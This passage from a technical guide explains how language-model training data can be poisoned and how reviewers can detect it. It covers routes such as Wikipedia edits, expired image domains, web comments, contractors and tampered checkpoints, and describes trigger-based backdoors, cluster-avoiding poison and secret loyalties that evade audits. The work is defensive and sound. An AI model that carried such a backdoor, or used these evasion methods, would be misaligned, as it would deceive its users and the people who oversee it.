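Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, has 3,059 billion tokens, including 6.0 billion (0.20%) from public-domain books and 4.3 billion (0.14%) from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). These percentages don't show that anyone can edit Wikipedia, while an outsider has little chance of changing an old book.

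If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, a reviewer needs to know who could have added text to a source as well as how large the source is. Document counts also help, because they show what share of a source a few hundred documents would be. Dolma has 56,000 documents from books and 6.2 million from encyclopedias, so a few hundred altered encyclopedia entries would be a far smaller share of their source than the same number of altered books.

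### Wikipedia edits

Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was taken, even if editors correct the article minutes later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. They based this on records of how quickly editors had reversed earlier edits, and made none of their own. The estimate assumes that nothing else stops the attacker, and the team expects bans and limits on editing speed to lower it.

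Zhang and colleagues, who used Dolma in their 2024 pretraining experiments, converted this into a share of the corpus. They took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of the data and concluded that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of it. In Dolma's own table, however, 4.3 is the number of *billions* of tokens, so the 0.27% is probably a mix-up. With the correct share, the result is about thirty times smaller:

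0.14% × 6.5% ≈ 0.009%

Even after this correction, 6.5% of 6.2 million documents is about 400,000, or 1,600 times the 250 that worked in the pretraining study. A reviewer who looks only at shares would miss this and consider the matter settled.

Wikipedias in other languages may be easier to alter. Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 of them and found 22 more exposed than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. They think such high rates are unlikely in practice. Still, multilingual models often depend more on Wikipedia than English models do, so a reviewer of a model for a smaller language should check Wikipedia early.

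When editors on English Wikipedia reverse a bad edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time and within a day 90% of the time. The people who make a snapshot can therefore remove most vandalism by holding the snapshot for a day and then applying the corrections. A reviewer can ask whether a developer's copy had such a delay.

### Data that changes after the check

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. This is common for collections of captioned images. Whoever controls an address can change its contents after the dataset's creators have looked at them, and someone else can buy an address when its owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. In a test on their own copy of one of these datasets, replacing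 1,000 of about 400 million images made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes for their images. However, of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though many sites had probably just resized or re-encoded them.

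A reviewer should ask when the contents of each source became fixed, and whether anyone has confirmed that the developer trained on that version.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let visitors add text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They examined 181,857 pages in a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments in archived copies with their own text, without posting anything on live sites, and processed the pages with the public tools used for Olmo 3's corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one:

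3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

About 0.13% of crawled pages, or one in 750, could carry a planted comment into the corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the corpus's documents. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of all crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering.

The estimate counts every page with comments. In a larger sample, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account, which would reduce the figure to roughly 0.03% for an attacker who doesn't create accounts. That is still 300,000 documents per billion crawled pages. However, the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words and sat inside someone else's page, so these documents are not equivalent to the 250 in the pretraining study, which were much longer and existed only to teach the backdoor. The result also depends on one set of filters, and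 commercial developers may use others.

The team found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because ads load separately from the page. Advertising might otherwise have been an equally easy way to add text to the data, since a buyer can place text on thousands of sites at once. A route that looks open may not work, which is a reason to ask for measurements.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether comment-style text affects a model. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor, then compared the probabilities of answers favoring each. When this text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favored company in 63.7% of comparisons, versus 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, these figures fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. Larger models generally kept less of the effect.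 In the agent experiment described earlier, by contrast, fine-tuning made a backdoor easier to trigger. So there is better evidence that outsiders can get text into a corpus through comments than that doing so changes a finished assistant.

### Contractors, downloaded datasets and model-written text

Fewer people write the data for later training stages, but each of them can supply a larger part of it. One contractor could write enough examples to plant a backdoor like the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took fewer than 100. Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks are less practical than planting web pages, because companies often check this data by hand. That is reassuring only if the developer can show that someone checked it. The record should also name the people or firms that wrote the examples, since a supplier may subcontract the work or give it to a language model.

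Developers also download fine-tuning sets that strangers have uploaded. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's November 2026 report on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. Recording a downloaded set only as "public dataset" is too vague, because a reviewer needs to know the uploader, the exact version and its hash.

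If a model wrote part of the data by rewriting web pages, the record should also include the people who wrote the original pages. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages that contained planted text. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 6.7% for a trigger phrase and 1.2% for gibberish. Paraphrasing seems to defend fairly well against a fixed trigger but poorly against a false claim.

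### Ready-made models

Many companies start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that someone else trained. They inherit all of its training data, usually without a list of it. *Trained to betray* includes poisoned checkpoints in the same warning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted when others adapted the models to new tasks.

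A checkpoint can also contain a backdoor that did not come from its training data. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers gave a capable agent a hidden backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so a complete and honest record of the training data would not reveal the backdoor. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

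A downloaded checkpoint should have its own entry in the record, listing its publisher, its version and whether its hash matches the one the publisher provided. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the publisher computed the hash, but the publisher or an earlier supplier could have altered the model before then.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

Some people now openly publish bad data as a protest. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement to feed AI systems misleading material until they become less useful.

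In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed the output of three tools used against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, and website owners who support the project can serve it to AI crawlers in place of their own pages. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which lead a crawler through an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

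Some of this material has reached the archives that developers use. In its crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites run by the tools' developers: Poison Fountain's own, a Nepenthes site and a blogger's tarpit. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. The researchers found nothing from five other sites they checked. They also searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents.

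Ordinary filters do little to keep out Poison Fountain's code. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample of the code, yet a public filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Poison Fountain's code passes because it is well formed, which is what the filters check. This result applies only if someone uploads the code to public repositories, where that pipeline gets its files. Three pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose. They removed it mostly because it looked like technical documentation, and they removed genuine documentation for the same reason.

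Nobody knows whether any of this has affected a model, because the team did not train one on it. A large effect seems unlikely at present, because there are only fourteen documents and their mistakes differ, whereas the documents in a backdoor experiment all teach the same response. Varied mistakes probably act more like ordinary low-quality text, whose damage shrinks with its share of the corpus. Judging by the research on how models learn facts, a campaign that repeated one false claim in many wordings would be more worrying.

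### Whether it has happened to a production model

None of the works discussed here reports that planted training data changed a model that customers use. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in two image datasets and found nothing malicious. The only domain in the older dataset that fit the pattern they were looking for belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen its neuron-editing technique in use either, although that technique doesn't involve training data.

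The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because poisoned models are hard to detect, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, and outsiders rarely have the training data needed to confirm a case. A review can fairly describe planted data as a risk that researchers have demonstrated in experiments but that no one has confirmed in a commercial product.

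### A composition table with authors and dates

The table below records this information for four sources in the invented corpus, now including a small fine-tuning set. It leaves out code, which makes up nearly all of the rest. The entries are invented, but the counts are based on realistic document lengths.

| Source | Share | Documents | Independent authors or domains | Who can write to it | Date fixed | Stage | Checks done |
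|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 78% | 218 million | 10 million domains | Site owners, and visitors where comments are open | March 2026 | Pretraining | Automatic filters, duplicates removed |
| Licensed books | 8.5% | 221,000 | 300 publishers | Publishers | Before 2020 | Pretraining | Files match publishers' hashes |
| Encyclopedias | 1.5% | 5.6 million | Unknown | Anyone | February 2026 | Pretraining | One-day delay, reversed edits removed |
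| Customer-service examples | 0.01% | 40,000 | 1 supplier with 120 writers | The supplier's writers | Two weeks before release | Fine-tuning (last stage) | Format only |

A reviewer should look first at the customer-service examples, even though their 26 million tokens would appear as 0.0% if shares were rounded to one decimal place, as in the original table.

Each of the 120 writers supplied 333 examples on average, several times the number that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A format check would not detect a planted behavior, and there is no later training that might weaken it. Any template the supplier's examples share could also become a trigger. The set is small enough to examine properly. A reviewer can cover a good part of it in a week, but would get through practically none of the web pages in that time, because they contain 7,800 times as much text.

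Web pages come second, since millions of people can write to them and only automatic filters have checked them. Anyone can edit encyclopedias too, but many of the bad edits were removed during the delay. Books come last, even though they make up 850 times as much of the data as the customer-service examples. A count per author would make books look risky, because the average publisher supplied more than 700 books, but a publisher would have had to tamper with them years before this model existed.

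This order is a judgment, and a different entry could change it. For example, if two people had read all 40,000 customer-service examples and the developer had removed the supplier's template, web pages would rank first.

The column for independent authors is the hardest to fill in. One blogging platform is a single domain with millions of authors, but many unrelated websites can also deliver text from a single service, as with Poison Fountain. A developer that can't count authors should write "unknown", as in the encyclopedia row, and not substitute the number of domains without saying so.

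Developers could also split the web row. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where people can comment without an account and treating comments separately from the main text. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Giving a source less weight usually means including fewer of its documents, so the table should show the document count after weighting. Some developers instead repeat Wikipedia several times, so the model also sees any altered article several times. The table should list the number of repetitions beside the document count.

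Entries under "checks done" should name what someone looked for. A reviewer can learn little about planted text from "filtered for quality", given how much defective code passed such filters. Hashes and records of origin make the data easier to trace, but, as *Agents of Chaos* cautions, they don't establish that a model behaves safely. In the books row, for instance, the matching hashes show that the developer received the publishers' files, but not what a model might learn from them.

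## Searching the data for a small influential subset

A reviewer with a record of who could have written each source knows where to look first, but still has to find any harmful documents. The obvious first step is to read some of the data.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose 250 planted documents are scattered through the invented corpus of 260 billion tokens. At about 1,000 tokens per document, a round figure assumed here for all the calculations, the corpus has 260 million documents. The chance p that a randomly chosen document is a planted one is

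p = 250 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.00000096

A sample of n documents contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Documents read | Chance of seeing at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 62% |
| 3.1 million | 95% |

At one minute per document, reading 3.1 million would take one person about 26 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognize the planted document. If readers miss half of the planted documents they see, the sample has to be twice as large.

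When a reviewer finds no bad documents in a sample of n, the share of bad documents in the corpus is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, or 78,000 documents in this corpus. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence against contamination of 0.1%, but practically no evidence against the presence of 250 bad documents.

Sampling works much better when the reviewer can narrow the search. If all 250 documents were among the corpus's 5.6 million encyclopedia entries, a sample of 10,000 entries would have a 36% chance of including at least one. If 250 of the 40,000 customer-service examples were bad, a reviewer who read about 480 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. If only 50 were bad, the reviewer would need to read about 2,400 for the same chance, which one person can do in a week.

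### What a filter would have to achieve

Unlike a random sample, a filter can check every document. Its usefulness depends on the share of bad documents it catches and on its false alarm rate, the share of clean documents it flags.

In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. Suppose a developer therefore wants no more than 100 to remain. This isn't a safe limit for other behaviors, but it shows what the filter would have to do:

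| Planted documents | Documents the filter must catch | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

An attacker who expects a filter can simply plant more, so a catch rate that sounds high may not be enough.

False alarms are the bigger problem for a reviewer. At a rate of 1%, the filter flags 2.6 million clean documents. Even if it also catches all 250 planted ones, the reviewer has more than 10,000 clean documents to read for each planted one, and reading them all would take nearly as long as reading the sample of 3.1 million. A second filter with the same error rate could cut the number of clean documents to 26,000, but only if its errors were independent of the first filter's. Filters that look for similar features tend to wrongly flag the same documents.

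A developer can delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This removes 1% of the corpus, which may be an acceptable loss. The reviewer then knows that the filter ran, but not whether the corpus contained any bad documents. The reviewer should ask for the filter's catch rate, which is the share of bad documents it finds. A developer can measure this by hiding known bad documents in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the filter flags, although the result applies only to documents of that kind.

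*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that some planted traits survive content filtering even when the defender knows exactly how the poison got into the dataset.

### Searching for duplicates and clusters

Planted documents may resemble one another, so a search can look for similar documents without knowing what the planted ones contain. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. To find near copies, a program splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two documents share. If an attacker posted one page on 250 websites, these methods would probably find the copies, and developers who remove duplicates would probably keep only one.

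Cluster searches look for looser similarities between documents. A program turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists, and then looks for unusually tight groups. It can also group documents by the model's internal activity as it processes each one. A reviewer only has to read a few documents from each group, so if the poisoned documents do form a group, this takes much less work than random sampling.

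Searching the data often won't reveal a small influential subset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Gradient* that older detectors assume poisoned examples share a false label and cluster together. Newer filters for language models look for an explicit trigger with a fixed response. The insecure-code examples that cause emergent misalignment have no trigger, and the harmful behavior they produce is unrelated to code.

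An attacker can also avoid clusters on purpose. For the agent backdoor, Hu and colleagues had a language model list 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field, and 50 styles, such as forum answers, change logs and manual pages. That gives

20 × 500 × 50 = 500,000

combinations of topic and style, about as many as there were poisoned documents. A cluster search would probably put a poisoned forum answer about networking with other forum answers about networking. The more effective version of the attack was ordinary prose, so there was no conversation template to filter on either.

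Each of those documents had to link the trigger to the attacker's command, so a search for rare strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents might find the command's web address. But many legitimate addresses recur in the same way, for example in instructions for installing software. If the poison is a false claim in many different wordings, the documents may have no rare string in common.

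### Tracing a behavior back to training examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples made an unwanted answer the model has given more likely. The reviewer supplies the prompt and the answer, together called the query. Most attribution methods use gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight in the model, how fast the loss on some text would change if that weight changed.

The simplest version, gradient similarity, has four steps:

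1. Calculate the gradient for the query.
2. Calculate the gradient for each training example.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Rank the training examples by the total.

A high total means that a training step on the example would also make the unwanted answer more probable.

Influence functions estimate something more exact, which is how much the loss on the query would change if the developer removed one example and retrained the model. Call the example's gradient g_z, the query's gradient g_q and the number of training examples n. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing one example leaves an imbalance of g_z ÷ n, and the weights move until the balance returns. How far they move depends on H, the Hessian, a table of how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. The movement Δθ satisfies

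HΔθ = g_z ÷ n

so Δθ = H⁻¹g_z ÷ n. The loss on the query then changes by

g_q · Δθ = (g_q · H⁻¹g_z) ÷ n

If this is positive, removing the example would make the unwanted answer less likely.

Accounting for the loss's curvature can change which training example ranks as more influential. Suppose a model has two weights, the query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (0, 2). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. Now suppose the curvature is 8 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 2, so the order reverses. A's score falls because the rest of the training data strongly constrains the first weight, so removing A would hardly change that weight.

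### What attribution costs and how far to trust it

Nobody can calculate H for a large model. For a model with 13 billion weights, H would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out, but they still need a gradient for every training example they score. If the model was trained on its pretraining corpus in a single pass, computing gradients for the whole corpus takes roughly as much computation as the original training.

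Researchers therefore often score a sample. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used 5 million sentences from its corpus. If a reviewer scored 5 million random documents from the invented corpus, the sample would contain, on average, only about five of the 250 planted documents, and even a perfect ranking would miss the rest.

Sindlinger and colleagues also review weaknesses in the theory. The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a language model that far. Removing one example has such a small effect that random differences between training runs can hide it. And a method that considers one example at a time can miss the combined effect of a group. This last weakness is important here because a model might learn a backdoor just as well from 249 documents as from 250, so each document would look unimportant.

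To test whether the methods work anyway, the team trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the examples that had the property. If only the full-corpus model learned it, those examples were the likely source, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property itself. How often they did depended on the property, the model's size and the method.

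In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that state a given fact. In another study, of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases. A reviewer investigating a false claim should probably search for its key terms before using an attribution method.

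A more basic limit is that attribution needs a query. It suits investigations after an incident, when somebody has a record of what the model did. A reviewer worried about a backdoor but who has never seen it activate has no output to trace.

### Insecure code in gradient space

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution because the training examples and the resulting behavior have no subject in common. Reddy and colleagues took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. For queries, they collected harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure training examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were, on average, to those of the harmful answers.

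The measure was AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Model that supplied the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it | After it, with the other model's harmful answers as queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
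| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

Attribution recovered a connection for Mistral that could not be seen by comparing the texts, but the connection was weak for Qwen. With Mistral's harmful answers as queries, the Qwen ranking was worse than guessing, and a reviewer who trusted it would mostly have investigated the secure code.

To search a dataset this way, a reviewer needs a model that has already become misaligned, along with examples of its bad answers. Neither model gave much of a signal before it was trained on the insecure code, so the method can't screen a dataset before a model has been trained on it.

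Even 0.865 is less impressive after accounting for false alarms. If the scores of secure and insecure examples followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones for Mistral and 2.5% for Qwen. The scores can therefore help reviewers decide which examples to read first, but they are much too weak to establish that a dataset is free of insecure examples.

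### Comparing datasets when the trait is unknown

When there is no behavior to trace, a reviewer can compare a suspicious dataset with a clean one and look for a systematic difference. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda introduced one such method, GradDiff, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026). They note that a language model can judge documents one by one when the behavior is obvious in the text. This is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the whole dataset, as in subliminal learning.

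GradDiff looks for a planted trait without being given a description of it. Rosser and colleagues tested it on the data from *Phantom Transfer*, which comes in poisoned and clean versions, and identified the trait.

Pairing helps because most of what varies between documents, such as the subject of the prompt, is the same in both versions and cancels out. Averaging over many pairs then reduces the random variation that remains. If a trait shifts some measurement by a twentieth of its usual random variation, the shift is too small to notice in a single pair. Averaging over 10,000 pairs shrinks the random variation a hundredfold, so the shift is five times as large as what remains.

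The method needs a clean version of the same dataset, which real suppliers don't provide, but a reviewer can make a substitute by having a trusted model answer the same prompts. *Phantom Transfer* is a controlled test, and success on it doesn't show that the method would find a trait in a production dataset with many sources.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried this with text embeddings, which take far less compute than gradients. They subtracted the embedding of a clean reference answer from that of each suspicious answer, averaged the differences over the dataset, and found the terms in a large vocabulary closest to the result. When the reference answers came from an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the data, a term related to the hidden bias was among the 20 closest for 97% of datasets. Terms related to a wrong bias appeared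 in 7% of comparisons. When the reference answers came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

The terms usually pointed to a broad category. For a dataset biased toward Catholicism, they included "spirituality" and "religion", which would be enough for a reviewer to know what to test. The method can't distinguish a bias in favor of something from a bias against it. Each dataset in the experiment also had a single bias and came entirely from one biased model, whereas a real dataset might be only partly affected.

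A third approach compares what different datasets do to a model's weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had one biased teacher model write datasets for seven different tasks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same student on each. Every dataset changes the student's weights, and the team reasoned that the teacher's hidden trait should contribute about the same amount to every change, while useful skills should contribute very different amounts depending on the task. They look for the consistent part with the formula

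û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait.

Across three datasets, a trait might contribute 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a skill 10, 4 and 4. The skill's average is six times the trait's, but dividing each average by the variance across datasets gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the trait dominates the estimate.

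Egan and colleagues recovered hidden animal preferences this way in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To learn what a direction means, they exaggerate it in the model and read the answers, which start to mention the preferred animal in reply to unrelated prompts. The formula returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, and they describe it as a screening step. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, so a reviewer with one batch from one supplier can't use it.

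### Removing the suspects and retraining

All of these searches identify examples that may cause a behavior. The strongest test of whether they do is to remove them, retrain the model in the same way and see whether the behavior changes. Attribution researchers also use retraining to check their methods. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), one standard measure is how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

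Reddy and colleagues ran such a test on the 939,343 fine-tuning examples behind Tülu 3. Earlier research had found that ordinary, harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safety training, and that a few examples may cause most of the effect. Luxi He and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen by their gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 randomly chosen examples.

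To make a search of this size practical, the team left out the curvature, used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each gradient heavily. Scoring all the examples with a 600-million-parameter model took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. The queries were 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. The team removed the 20% of examples most similar to these answers, fine-tuned several models on the rest, and attacked the models by adding an optimized string of characters to harmful requests. For comparison, they also removed 20% at random and the 20% that a language model judged least safe.

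The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

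The random removals make these results convincing because they separate the effect of the gradient method from the effect of removing any data. For the largest model, removing the examples chosen by the gradient method produced a drop from 11.7% to 7.0%, while removing random examples produced a drop of two points. General ability stayed about the same, so the safer models had not simply become worse at everything.

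The amount of data removed also mattered. For the small Llama model, attack success fell steadily as the gradient filter removed more data, from 38.0% with nothing removed to 30.3% with 20% removed, but it was back up to 39.0% with 40% removed. With the judge as the filter, attack success was lowest at 35.0%, with 10% removed, and rose to 43.0% with 40% removed. Reddy and colleagues think that beyond a certain point a filter starts to discard examples that support safety. A developer who reports only one removal fraction may have picked one that happened to work well, so a reviewer can ask for results at other fractions.

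The result applies to the nearly 188,000 removed examples as a group and doesn't show that any one of them was harmful. The filter removed 39.4% of the WildJailbreak subset, including some examples in which the assistant properly refuses a harmful request. In a mathematics subset, it removed examples with Python error messages 1.71 times as often as expected, and the team suggests that failed tool use may weaken safety. They stress that this is only a pattern. Testing the explanation would require removing just those examples and training again.

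### When nothing changes after removal

If a behavior persists after some examples are removed, those examples may still have contributed to it, because others can teach the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work in which researchers removed every instance of an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", and models still learned it from related constructions.

Removing the obvious examples of an unwanted trait may also fail to improve the model's persona. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* considers one possible reason, which is that every assistant persona consistent with the remaining data also has the trait.

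The reverse test, training on only the suspected examples, is also unreliable, because Clarke and colleagues found examples that had little effect until clean data was added. Removing the suspected examples from the full mixture at least tests their effect alongside the rest of the training data.

### The cost of retraining and the trouble with small models

A minimal test compares models trained on three datasets: the full one, one without the suspected examples, and one without a random set of the same size. Using three random seeds for each dataset requires nine training runs. This may take days for a fine-tuning set, but few developers will run pretraining nine times at a reviewer's request, because it is the most expensive stage of development.

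A developer also cannot easily find the documents responsible by splitting the corpus in half and keeping whichever half still produces the behavior. With 250 planted documents, each half would contain about 125, which may be too few to produce the backdoor. Removing one source at a time is more promising, because documents planted through the same route would be removed together.

To reduce compute, developers usually retrain a smaller model on less data, but either change can hide an effect. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same poisoned documents produced a weak backdoor in the smallest model and a strong one in the largest. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have badly underestimated the backdoor in the largest.

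Shrinking the corpus causes a different error. A random 1% of the invented corpus has 2.6 million documents and the same percentages of web text, code and books as the original, but it would contain only two or three of the 250 planted documents. A developer who wants to test a group of suspicious documents on a small scale should therefore keep all of them and shrink only the rest, then repeat the test on at least two models of different sizes to see whether the effect grows with model size.

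## Testing the trained model for effects the data review missed

Testing a finished model costs far less than retraining one, and anyone who can send it prompts can do some of the testing. But a test can reveal a backdoor only if a prompt activates the backdoor, and ordinary evaluation prompts almost never do.

### Why ordinary evaluations miss a backdoor

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to name the capital of a country and ignore any wrong guess the user included. The poisoned versions agreed with nearly every wrong guess when the prompt contained a short trigger phrase. Without the phrase, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, as clean models did.

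A benchmark score is an average, so, like the average loss, it hardly changes when the trigger is rare in the test and doesn't change at all when the trigger is absent. If 5 of 10,000 questions contained the trigger and the model got them all wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. For a model that scores 88% on a test of that size, the choice of questions alone typically moves the score by about 0.3 points.

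A tester has almost no chance of finding a trigger by trying phrases at random, because the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's main model allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. However, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger often works. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and a tester still needs some idea of which phrases to try.

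### Writing tests from what the data review found

The data review can suggest which prompt features to test. For each subset that is small, distinctive or written by outsiders, the reviewer lists features that its examples share and a user's prompt could also have, such as a topic, a template, a recurring name or a source tag. The reviewer then asks the model the same questions with and without each feature. Dubiński and colleagues used such matched questions to expose misalignment that appeared only in fishing and maritime contexts.

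Take the invented set of 40,000 customer-service examples. Suppose the review found that 900 of them came from a subcontractor, that all 900 concern hotel bookings, and that each starts with a ticket header the other examples don't have. Nothing in them looks wrong. The reviewer writes 300 everyday questions and a hotel version of each. For instance, "My landlord won't return my deposit" becomes "My hotel won't return my deposit". The model answers every question once with the ticket header and once without it, and a grader counts the answers that recommend something harmful or dishonest. The results might look like this:

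| Questions | Without the ticket header | With the ticket header |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1 of 300 | 14 of 300 |
| About hotels | 2 of 300 | 17 of 300 |

The topic makes little difference, but the header does. If the header had no effect, each of the 15 bad answers to general questions would be about equally likely to appear in either column, and the chance of at least 14 appearing in the header column would be 16 ÷ 2¹⁵, or about 0.05%. An evaluation that used only general questions without the header would have found one bad answer in 300 and probably passed the model.

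Three checks make the result more trustworthy. The reviewer should run the same prompts on the model from before fine-tuning, in case it already reacted badly to ticket headers. Testing a similar header from another supplier would show whether the effect is specific to the original header. The grader should see the answers without the header, because it could influence the grades.

A review that finds 20 such features needs 20 sets of prompts, or 6,000 answers at 300 each, which is practical for most models. But 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will produce about one false positive on average, so the reviewer should repeat any positive result with new questions before reporting it. Some backdoors also need two features at once. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built one that activated only when the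 user claimed to work for a certain kind of employer and asked for a policy opinion. Twenty features make 190 pairs, so a reviewer will usually test only pairs of features that occur together in the data, like the hotels and the ticket header.

Testing without such a lead can fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favor one person. Audits of the models' outputs found nothing until the auditors knew who that person was, and little after that. However, a language model that read samples of the training data did flag poisoned examples.

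### What a clean result means

When a model gives no bad answers in n tests, the same limit of 3 ÷ n applies as for a clean sample of documents. It comes from a short calculation. If the true rate of bad answers is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

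| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that expects a million requests of this kind could therefore still get up to 10,000 bad answers after 300 clean tests, or up to 1,000 bad answers after 3,000 clean tests.

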